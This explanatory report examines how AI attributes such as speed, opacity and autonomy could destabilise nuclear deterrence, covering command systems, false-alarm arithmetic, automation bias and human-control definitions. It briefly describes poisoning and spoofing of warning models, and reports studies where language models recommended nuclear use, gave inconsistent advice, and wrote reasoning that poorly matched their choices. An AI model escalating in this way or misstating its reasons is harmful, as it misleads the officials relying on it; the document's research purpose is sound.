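# Talks among nuclear-armed states on which attributes of AI destabilise deterrence

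## Nuclear deterrence, command systems and where AI enters

Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) observed that all nine are modernising their nuclear forces while investing in military AI. Governments broadly accept that using AI in connection with nuclear weapons carries risks, but they have said much less about which properties of the technology create those risks. Some experts want them to hold talks on this narrower question.

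So far leaders have mostly talked about who decides. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen two years later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving "SI" (super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). He said they had also agreed that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

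These statements specify that a human must decide, but almost nothing about which properties of an AI system would make war more likely. Bessent came closest by naming autonomy, the only system property he mentioned. Some governments have gone further on their own. The British Ministry of Defence wrote in 2022 of "machine-speed escalation", according to Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. The same SIPRI researchers found that Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had not yet taken a clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons. Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that even the principle of human control lacks agreed definitions.

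### Deterrence and the two halves of strategic stability

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a nuclear response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. Deterrence has worked if Russian leaders hold back from striking American cities because they expect to lose their own in return.

The threat of retaliation depends on the weapons that would survive an attack. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack a second-strike capability. States usually rely on submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers for this, because an attacker has trouble finding them. Suppose a state has 100 warheads and expects a surprise attack to destroy 90 of them, leaving ten for retaliation. If better sensors let the attacker destroy 98, only two remain. Destroying about a tenth more warheads has cut the retaliation the attacker faces by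 four fifths. A modest advance in finding weapons can therefore look alarming to the side that is hiding them.

At a three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin committed themselves to "maintaining strategic stability" in a joint text quoted by Croucher (2026) in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. Experts define the term differently. Su and colleagues take it to mean that states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) and no incentive to build up their nuclear forces (arms race stability).

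Crisis stability fails when a government thinks waiting is more dangerous than striking first. For example, two hostile states whose missiles sit in silos at known locations might each conclude during a crisis that whoever fires first will destroy much of the other's force. Each would then have a reason to fire, even if neither wanted a war. Arms race stability can fail in peacetime. Pakistan has worked on fitting several independently aimed warheads to its medium-range missiles, and Su and colleagues attribute this partly to India's use of AI to improve its missile defences. Such changes make the arsenals larger and harder to defend against, but don't necessarily bring either country closer to launching.

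Chernavskikh and Palayer use a narrower definition that covers only incentives to strike first. The choice of definition affects which AI properties count as destabilising. An AI system that leads a rival to build more missiles, but gives no one a reason to strike first, is destabilising only under the wider definition.

The two halves can also conflict. A state that doubts its second strike can build more silos or put more missiles on road-mobile launchers, which its rival may then try to match. Or it can adopt launch on warning, which allows it to retaliate after it detects an attack but before the warheads land. This protects the threat of retaliation but relies on the warning being correct.

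Not every path to nuclear use depends on incentives. Chernavskikh and Palayer distinguish deliberate escalation, which a state intends, from inadvertent escalation, where it crosses a rival's threshold without foreseeing the result, and accidental escalation, which follows from a mistake or an unauthorised act. A conventional strike that happens to damage the other side's nuclear deterrent could cause inadvertent escalation, and a faulty alarm could cause accidental escalation. Much of the worry about AI concerns inadvertent and accidental escalation, which a definition based on incentives captures rather poorly.

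### From sensor to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures that warn of attack and carry out nuclear decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, describes nuclear use as the end of a long process involving many interdependent systems, rather than a single choice by one leader. Shanahan notes that leaders might have days or weeks for this process in some crises, but only minutes under launch on warning.

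In simplified form, the process has six steps. First, satellites and radars watch for missile launches. Second, officers assess whether a signal is a real attack, how large it is and where it came from. Third, commanders and senior officials advise on options, drawn largely from plans that military staffs prepared long before. Fourth, the political leadership decides. In the United States that is the president; in India it is the political council of the Nuclear Command Authority, advised by a separate executive council. Fifth, the order has to reach the forces in a form they can trust, and some weapons carry devices that block arming or launch without the right code. Sixth, crews in submarines, bombers and missile units carry out the order.

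A Soviet false alarm in September 1983 shows why it helps to keep the steps separate. An early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, did not report an attack because he thought it unlikely that the Americans would launch only five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and relatively untested. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, attributes the alarm to unusual sunlight passing through clouds. The error arose in sensing, and Petrov stopped it at the assessment step before it reached anyone who could order a launch.

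American doctrine divides the same work into five functions. Two of them, force management and planning, are continuous and include maintaining the weapons and revising the war plans. Situation monitoring corresponds roughly to sensing and assessment, decision-making to advice and decision, and force direction to the order and its execution. The doctrine also separates nuclear command and control, which is the president's exercise of authority, from NC3, which is the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people through which that authority reaches the forces.

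In China, according to Su and colleagues, the term NC3 refers primarily to the software and applications in technical command systems, whereas the American definition covers whole infrastructures for awareness, planning, decision and force management. A Chinese and an American official could therefore both promise to limit AI "in NC3" and mean quite different systems.

### Where AI is in use or under discussion

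Discussion of AI inside NC3 centres on three functions. In strategic warning, AI would sift data from satellites, radars and intelligence sources for signs of an attack. It might find them sooner, giving leaders more time, but Messmer warns that it might also raise a false alarm. In targeting, AI can help select targets, guide weapons precisely and work out how to get past missile defences. Decision support, the broadest of the three, covers software that gathers, analyses and passes on information, sometimes with recommendations, to a human who decides.

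Among the six steps, warning falls under sensing and assessment, decision support under assessment and advice, and targeting under planning and later under execution. Leaders' clearest promise is to keep the decision itself for humans, and none of these three uses falls under that step. France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a wider promise in 2022, to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. But their paper does not mention AI, as Shanahan notes, and governments have yet to specify which actions count as critical.

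Chernavskikh and Palayer identify two places outside NC3 where AI also enters. The first is delivery vehicles. Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-armed underwater craft, will reportedly operate autonomously. The second is conventional military systems, many of which share equipment with nuclear forces. American early-warning satellites look for both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander system can fire missiles with nuclear or conventional warheads. An AI-assisted cyberattack on an early-warning satellite might have a purely conventional purpose, but the victim could still read it as an attempt to blind its nuclear forces.

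Shanahan thinks these indirect routes are the less understood part of the problem. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many other networks and sensors feed into them or could. If an intelligence analyst uses a language model to summarise reports on troop movements, and the summary goes into an assessment and then a briefing, a president weighing nuclear options may never learn that AI was involved. Shanahan would at a minimum require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options.

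It is hard to establish how much of this has already happened. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or into formal decision procedures. A year later Kimball, of the Arms Control Association, wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to integrate AI tools into nuclear command and control as well as into conventional systems. The situation may have changed during that year, or the two may define "nuclear command" differently. Neither lists the systems in enough detail to settle the question.

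Official remarks do not settle the question either. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. The commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces said in December 2024 that the AI his service was introducing for some routine operations was not yet fully worked out. When a member of the House of Lords asked about AI in NC3, the British Ministry of Defence replied that research into the risks was under way. Su and colleagues found that several nuclear-armed states had explored AI for warning systems, but could not tie this work directly to the sensor networks that China and others are building. The most cautious interpretation is that some countries already use AI to handle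 information relevant to nuclear decisions, but that outsiders cannot tell how deeply it is built into their command systems.

### Why talks might start from attributes

An attribute is a property of an AI system, such as how fast it works, how hard its reasoning is to follow, or how much it does without a person's approval. A function is the job the system performs, and a weapon is what does the damage. Poseidon, an underwater craft, is a weapon. Steering it towards a target is a function, and autonomy is an attribute.

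AI systems that serve the same function can have very different attributes. Messmer contrasts two kinds of model that could serve in early warning. A rules-based system follows fixed logic, so it gives the same answer each time and an engineer can retrace its steps. A neural network learns patterns from data, and even its operators may struggle to explain why it reached a particular answer. A ban on AI in early warning would cover both, whereas an agreement about opacity would cover only the neural network and could also apply to targeting or decision support.

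The main argument for starting with attributes is that such talks can cover so much. They can begin before Beijing and Washington agree on where NC3 ends, and they can include conventional systems that fall outside it under any definition. Shanahan argues that the mere perception that a state is bringing AI into its nuclear command could be destabilising. Two governments can discuss what they would fear in such a system even if neither has admitted to having one, and even if none exists. Su and colleagues consider bans on whole classes of technology less promising, because states expect those technologies to give them a strategic advantage.

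Few attributes are dangerous in every function, though, so a list of them is a weak starting point until it is connected to functions. Speed in sorting radar data may give a leader several extra minutes, while speed in producing strike options may pressure the same leader to use them. Attributes also come in degrees, so two governments could agree that opacity is a problem and still disagree about how much of it a warning system may have.

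In October 2025, Su and colleagues proposed that nuclear-armed states could work in pairs or larger groups to identify which attributes of AI systems they find destabilising, including for deterrence. The states could then consider how each risk might appear in different command functions, and how to reduce it. Su and colleagues argued that states already recognise, in general terms, that AI in nuclear systems is risky, but understand human control differently and have not defined what it covers. Without a more specific shared understanding, they argued, common norms and standards will be slow to develop.

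## Speed and opacity in warning and decision support

Speed and opacity matter most in the first steps from sensor to launch, when officers have minutes to judge whether an attack is real and leaders have minutes to respond. AI could lengthen or shorten that time. If the system is opaque, officers and leaders may be unable to check its output before time runs out.

### How many minutes there are

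An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A government that wants to launch on warning has to detect the attack, confirm it, decide how to respond and launch its own missiles within that time. It cannot undo a mistake, because a ballistic missile cannot be recalled after launch. Launch on warning appeals mostly to states with missiles in fixed silos. A state that trusts its submarines to survive an attack can wait to see whether the warning was real.

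The table below shows a time budget for such a state, in minutes. The figures are invented, and the short-range columns assume that staff complete every step in half the usual time.

| Step | Intercontinental missile | With AI halving assessment | Short-range missile | With instant assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Detect the launch | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Assess and confirm | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
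| Reach and brief the leader | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Send the order and launch | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Left for the decision | 12 | 16 | None (4 short) | 0 |

Faster assessment gives the leader 16 minutes instead of 12 to decide how to respond to an intercontinental missile. With a short-range missile, even an instant assessment leaves no time to decide, because detection, briefing and launch take up the whole flight. A government in that position has to give up launching on warning, authorise commanders in advance, or hand more of the sequence to machines.

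India and Pakistan are in roughly this position. Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI point out that short flight times between neighbours increase the pressure to retaliate against anything that looks like a nuclear attack. They add that proximity can restrain a government, since fallout from a strike on a neighbour may drift back over its own territory.

On 10 May 2025, during a four-day conflict, India struck the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, where Pakistan's army has its headquarters, with BrahMos cruise missiles. In July, Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said the military had had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming BrahMos carried a nuclear warhead. India describes the BrahMos as a conventional weapon. Sanaullah had an interest in making India look reckless, and Pakistan has not published radar data that would confirm the figure.

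The figure is at least physically plausible. A BrahMos covers about one kilometre per second. If it flies 15 metres above flat ground, a radar on a 20-metre mast can first detect it from about 34 kilometres away, or roughly 34 seconds before impact. A missile flying at an altitude of 10 kilometres would be detectable for several minutes, as would a low-flying one tracked by a radar aircraft.

AI would have been of limited help here. Software could probably have identified the type of missile within a second or so from its speed and path, but Sanaullah's question was about the warhead, which a radar track doesn't show. Pakistan learned the answer when the missile landed. Faster processing helps when sensors have already collected the relevant information and people are slow to work through it.

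### Whether AI adds minutes or removes them

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, sets out both sides of this dispute. The optimistic argument is that an algorithm that recognises a launch sooner gives the person who has to respond more time. Horowitz draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgement and slower, deliberate reasoning. A leader with a few more minutes can reason more deliberately, and is less likely to order a hasty strike on a false warning. Tired or badly trained people also make mistakes that software might avoid.

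The pessimistic argument applies even if AI is kept out of warning systems. If AI speeds up conventional war, leaders may fear losing, or being killed, before they can decide carefully whether to use nuclear weapons. They might then adopt launch on warning, or authorise commanders in advance to fire. So a state could install software that saves four minutes of assessment and still end up with a more dangerous posture, because its rival's conventional forces have also become faster.

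Leaders may also not get to use the saved time to think. If a command gets its assessment four minutes earlier and then expects an answer four minutes earlier, the leader has no more time to decide than before. Chernavskikh and Palayer worry that decision-support tools will push officials to react faster, which makes miscalculation more likely. Speeding up decisions was General Cotton's stated aim for American nuclear forces.

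In the most alarming version of the argument, two automated systems react to each other. Suppose software in state A detects that state B's mobile missile launchers are leaving their garrisons and recommends a higher alert level. A's officers approve this within two minutes. B's software detects the change in A's radio traffic and recommends dispersing more launchers, which B's officers also approve. If each exchange takes five minutes, the two sides go through 12 rounds in an hour. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a message between Kennedy and Khrushchev could take hours to arrive.

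In this example a person approves every step, so a rule requiring human approval would not stop the spiral. Someone would have to pause and ask whether the other side was merely responding to them. The spiral can occur only if both sides can see each other's moves quickly, both read precautions as threats, and neither can stop to telephone the other. One slow participant is enough to break it, so a fast system on one side is less dangerous in this respect than fast systems on both. This is a reason for rivals to discuss speed together.

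Horowitz gives several reasons to doubt the pessimistic case. Militaries want their systems to work and test them strictly, and leaders dislike losing control over decisions about escalation. War plans already allow for rapid conventional defeat. Horowitz concedes that this last argument is weaker where nuclear and conventional forces share command systems.

There is no direct evidence on this, because states have only begun to bring modern AI into the nuclear domain. Horowitz predicts that the more confidence a state has in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that could make escalation happen at machine speed. This seems right, but it implies that AI is most likely to buy time for states with long flight times and forces that would survive an attack. These states are under the least pressure to hurry. A state with a small arsenal and a hostile neighbour would value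 the extra minutes most but, judging by the time budget, would gain the fewest.

### What an alarm is worth

A quick warning is useful only if it is likely to be true, and when an event is very rare, even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a warning system produces one assessment a day and that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 10 million. The system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of days without one.

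Over 10 million days, one would expect a single attack, which the system would almost certainly detect. One would also expect about 10,000 false alarms. So when the alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is about 1 in 10,000. In symbols, using Bayes' rule:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.0000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.001 × 0.9999999) ≈ 0.0001

The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate and on how likely an attack was to begin with, as the next table shows.

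| Situation | Prior chance of attack | Attacks detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1 in 10 million | 99% | 0.1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| AI cuts false alarms a hundredfold | 1 in 10 million | 99% | 0.001% | About 1 in 100 |
| System adjusted to miss fewer attacks | 1 in 10 million | 99.9% | 1% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Starting system in a severe crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 0.1% | About 1 in 2 |

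The second row is the best argument for AI in early warning. If machine learning could tell sunlight on clouds from a rocket plume far more reliably than older software, each alarm would be much more likely to be real, though 99 out of 100 would still be false. The last row shows why crises are so dangerous. The same alarm from the same machine is now as likely to be true as not, purely because relations between the two states have deteriorated. How likely an attack was before the alarm is a political judgement that a sensor can't make. A real crisis would probably also raise the false-alarm rate, as forces disperse and both sides jam each other's equipment.

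Stanislav Petrov reasoned in a broadly similar way during the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, when he told his superiors that the Oko warning system had malfunctioned. Relations were poor after Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month, so he could not dismiss an attack as absurd. But Oko showed only five missiles, which suggested a false alarm. Suppose that half of all false alarms would show only a few missiles, while just one real American first strike in a hundred would do so. Seeing five missiles would then multiply the odds of a malfunction over an attack by 50. Petrov was drawing on his knowledge of American strategy, which was not part of the sensor data.

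The Oko case shows the value of a person who has information the software lacks and is allowed to disagree with its output. Oko did not use machine learning, as Horowitz notes, so the case is not evidence about modern AI. Horowitz worries that a state too confident in an algorithm might cut the number of watch officers, or keep them but leave them less inclined to suspect an error.

Another protection is a second sensor of a different kind. If a radar with the same error rates also reports an attack, the peacetime chance that the attack is real rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 11. This calculation assumes that the satellite's and radar's errors are independent. If one AI model processes both streams, or if developers trained two models on the same simulated attacks, a single flaw could produce both alarms, and the second would look to officers like confirmation of the first.

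Concern about missed attacks, or false negatives, has the opposite effect. Su and colleagues suggest that fear of failing to notice a precise, stealthy strike, whether nuclear or conventional, could drive states to adopt AI more widely and quickly. One of them, Lora Saalman, wrote in 2018 about this concern in China. It makes sense for a country with a relatively small arsenal, because a single undetected attack might destroy much of its ability to retaliate. Such a country might prefer the system in the third row of the table, which misses only one attack in a thousand but raises a false alarm about every 100 days.

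Two governments could therefore agree that unreliable warning is destabilising when one mainly fears false alarms and the other missed attacks. Each would then adjust its system in a way the other considers reckless. They would have to specify which kind of error an agreed item on reliability covers.

### Opaque systems and missing data

The black box problem is the difficulty of explaining a neural network's answers. It arises because training adjusts a very large number of numerical settings in the network, and no single setting corresponds to a reason. An officer might see "launch detected, 97% confidence" on a screen, with no chain of steps to check. Engineers might be able to investigate the result over several weeks, but the officer has eight minutes at most.

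Experts disagree about how opacity would affect decision-makers. Chernavskikh and Palayer warn that an opaque recommendation can bias a decision-maker towards acting. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cyberspace governance whom Su and colleagues cite, expects opacity to make officials doubt the system's decisions in an emergency. Both could be right at different times. Horowitz suggests that users tend to trust a new technology too much at first and too little after it has disappointed them, even if it has since improved. Too much trust could lead to a launch in response to a false alarm, while too little might lead leaders to ignore a correct warning.

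Opacity would matter less if engineers could test these systems thoroughly, but nobody has a collection of real nuclear attacks to test them on. Horowitz writes that developers would have to use simulated attacks, which raises the risk of a flaw in the algorithm. In the invented example, a military would know the false alarm rate fairly well after some years, at least for peacetime, because every peaceful day provides data on it. The 99% detection rate, however, would come from simulations. If the designers have guessed wrongly about what an attack would look like, that figure measures only how well the software recognises their guess.

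The problem is smaller for some tasks. Missile tests and space launches provide plenty of data on real rocket plumes, from which a model can learn to recognise a single launch. It is much harder to learn from past data how to judge whether several launches, amid decoys and jamming, amount to an attack. Su and colleagues argue that the lack of data on the consequences of nuclear launches pushes developers towards large language models. These models learn from what people have written about nuclear war rather than from data on actual nuclear wars.

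Adversaries can also interfere with a model by corrupting its training data, which is known as data poisoning. For example, an intelligence service might slip altered images into a training set so that the model treats a particular pattern as harmless, then use that pattern years later to hide an attack. In spoofing, the attacker feeds false signals to a sound model while it is operating. Chernavskikh and Palayer add that hackers might extract sensitive information from a model or disable it at a crucial moment.

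Opacity makes poisoning harder to find, because engineers can't find the bad rule by reading through a neural network. They have to test for it, and their tests may not include the attacker's pattern. A government that suspects poisoning has reason to distrust both an alarm and the absence of one. A third party could also exploit this, for instance by spoofing one nuclear-armed state's sensors to make it suspect another.

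### How people treat a machine's advice

Promises of human control assume that a person will notice when a machine is wrong. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to miss a problem because no alarm sounded, or to act on an alarm that is false. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew overrode it, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

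*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the most relevant experiments, which gave a simple military task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Participants had seven or ten seconds to say whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds they did ten real ones, with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, which they could accept or ignore. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had finished its testing and training, and whether the suggestion was correct.

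Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. People who knew least about AI tended to avoid its advice, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and those with the most knowledge came closest to relying on it appropriately. If this holds for armed forces, a short introductory course might make officers more likely to rely too much on AI advice.

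Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers 14% of the time, against 23% for the civilians. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians leaned the other way. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated, and suggest that their training may be the reason.

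The 14% and 23% figures don't establish this on their own. They cover all advice, good and bad, from both humans and AI, so they mostly measure how readily people change their minds. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in the practice rounds against 52% for the civilians, so they had less reason to change their answers. The civilians took the survey three years earlier, before the spread of chatbots. Identifying an aircraft in a survey, for a small amount of course credit, is also very different from working a night shift at a warning centre. Still, the experiment suggests that automation bias varies between groups and may respond to training.

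The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions marked as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. In a warning centre, disagreeing with the machine could take a lot of extra work, such as calling other radar sites and explaining the disagreement to a general, with little time to do it.

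A more reliable system can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. The invented warning system in its original form raises a false alarm about every three years, so most officers would see several in a career and learn to be suspicious. If AI cuts the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, one occurs about every 274 years. An alarm would still have a 99% chance of being false, but the officer on duty would never have seen the system fail, and neither would anyone the officer had worked with.

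Militaries can respond by including false alarms in drills, and Horowitz thinks they have strong incentives to train warning officers against automation bias. It is still unclear how well such drills work when everyone believes an alarm is real.

### Language models in simulated crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London told Axios that nobody was giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that strategists already used such models for advice and would use them more (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). Several research groups have therefore put language models into simulated crises to see what the models recommend.

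In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run invented nations. Most models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the escalation as sudden and without a reliable pattern. The models tested are now several generations old.

Payne (2026) built a more elaborate game in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

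Tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons featured in 95% of the games, and 76% of games reached the level of threatening large-scale nuclear strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side threatened or carried out a nuclear strike, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

Nine games had no time limit in the story, and 12 had a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with a deadline. A military that tested such a model on slow-moving scenarios might conclude that it was cautious, and then consult it in a crisis with only minutes to decide. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines appeared only in particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

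Payne's game also suggests that a language model can be opaque even though it can write out its reasons, unlike a neural network that only classifies radar signals. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 repeatedly described how its position was getting worse and then chose restraint anyway, so its stated reasoning was a poor guide to its choice. An adviser who reads a model's explanation may be no closer to knowing why the model made its recommendation.

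Payne's games included random accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, and in two of them GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser, though still extreme, action before an accident raised it to that level. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on an online forum, objected that accidents could only escalate and happened 46 times across the 21 games. This is a fair objection to the figures on all-out war. The rules also encouraged escalation because the side that took the more severe action generally gained territory.

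The 95% figure also counts games rather than decisions. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total, or about 31 decisions per game with two players. If each decision had a 10% chance of being tactical nuclear use or worse, and the decisions were independent, about 96% of games would include at least one such decision. With a 2% chance per decision, the figure would be 47%. Models could therefore avoid nuclear weapons on most turns and still use them in 95% of games. How reassuring this is depends on how many turns a real crisis has.

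Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked models for single recommendations instead. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and put each version of each question to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and every model recommended actual use in under 2%. These rates are not directly comparable with Payne's much higher ones, because the models were answering isolated multiple-choice questions, with no opponent and no territory to win.

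For decision support, the models' inconsistency is the more troubling result. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once could not tell that asking again might have produced the opposite advice. Gemini gave the most consistent answers but also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%, so consistency does not imply caution.

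The advice also varied by state. Averaged across models, 31% of recommendations to North Korea involved nuclear threats or use, compared with 10% of those to the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because states have different doctrines and some do threaten early nuclear use. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike had a smaller effect, changing the rate by at most about eight percentage points.

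The language a model reasons in can change its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state facing an opponent that could not retaliate. When the state was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese or French. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of runs in English, 13% in Japanese and 100% in French. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. The rules guaranteed victory to anyone who launched, so the launch rates themselves mean little. The differences between languages matter more, because the strategic situation was the same in each and a sound adviser's recommendation should not depend on the language.

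Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who study nuclear war games with human players, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that people read too much into games between language models, which provide data about the models but very little about how people would behave. They are not surprised that the models escalate, because the classic texts on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on being believed, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible, but hard to test without access to that data.

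Their criticism applies less to the narrower question of whether a model would be a reliable adviser, since answering that requires data about the model. The studies support the modest conclusion that these models' recommendations changed with deadlines, language and simple repetition. Newer models have replaced most of those tested and may be more consistent.

None of this shows how a real command system would behave. A military would give a model its own instructions, classified documents and restricted tools, and Jensen and colleagues warn that a model configured this way may act differently from the versions they tested. They also had no human answers for comparison, so it is unknown whether experts would have agreed with themselves more than 43% of the time. Above all, the model's choice was final in these simulations, whereas in a command centre it would be one input among many for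 people who might ignore it. A more informative test would have trained officers use the configured system under time pressure, give them bad advice some of the time, and count how often they catch it.

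## Autonomy and the meaning of human control

A model's advice affects events only if a person acts on it or the system can act by itself. Autonomy (how much a system does without a person's approval) is the attribute governments have come closest to naming as destabilising. The American and Chinese leaders' statements of 2024 and 2026 both concern it. But arrangements described as "human control" can give people very different amounts of influence.

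### From advice to launch

A military can delegate varying amounts of the work between a warning and a launch to AI. The table lists six degrees of delegation, from least to most.

| Degree | What the system does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Gathers and summarises data | Assess the threat, choose a response and order it |
| Assessing | Judges whether an attack is under way | Check the judgement, choose a response and order it |
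| Recommending | Ranks possible responses | Choose from the list and give the order |
| Acting on approval | Carries out a response once someone approves it | Approve or refuse |
| Acting unless stopped | Carries out a response after a delay | Watch, and cancel if necessary |
| Acting alone | Carries out a response with no chance to cancel | Set the rules beforehand |

Some delegation to machines is long-standing. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that existing American early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches.

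Clarke's *Engaging the Younger Generations* uses the US Defense Department's 2012 definition of a human "in the loop", under which a person must select specific targets and authorise the system to engage them. A person "on the loop" supervises the system and can stop it, but the system can choose and attack targets without that person's input. "Human judgement" is a looser idea. A Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons, which Su and colleagues quote, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not specify when they must do so.

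A hypothetical AI system combines satellite and radar data, reports that missiles are probably on their way, and ranks three responses: launch the silo-based missiles, send the bombers into the air, or raise the alert level. Nothing happens until the leader approves one.

This system has a human in the loop on the usual reading, but less certainly under the 2012 definition, which requires the person to select the targets as well as authorise the attack. A leader who approves the top option on the list has authorised the attack, but the planners who wrote that option and the software that ranked it first did most of the selecting.

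Changing one setting would put the human on the loop instead, with the same software, screen and officers. The system might, for example, carry out its top-ranked option if nobody responds within three minutes. The difference matters most if an attack kills the leader or cuts communications with the command centre. A system that needs approval would then do nothing, while one that acts unless stopped would launch. An attacker who expects the system to wait for approval has a reason to target the people who give it, so a government that fears such a strike may be tempted to change the setting.

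Whether the system meets the standard of "appropriate" human judgement depends on what counts as appropriate. It might pass because officials spent months deciding which responses it could offer and when to switch it on. Or it might fail, even with a person pressing the button, because a leader with 90 seconds and no way to check the assessment isn't exercising much judgement.

A single system can also fall under several labels at once. The imagined system has a human in the loop for launching missiles, but it probably decides which of thousands of radar tracks to discard without anyone's approval.

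### American policy and law

In October 2022 the Biden administration published its Nuclear Posture Review, a formal statement of nuclear policy, which promised to "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain had published its own promise, in different words, four months earlier, though ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* describes the American one as the first in official policy by any of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). *Nukes and AI* also says that the American promise appeared in a paragraph about unintended escalation.

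The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order. A warning informs a presidential decision, so the imagined system would need a person at the assessment stage as well as at the final decision. But the administration did not list the critical actions, and the sentence permits AI in any of them as long as a person takes part. Su and colleagues point out that the United States applies the lower standard of human judgement to advanced conventional weapons.

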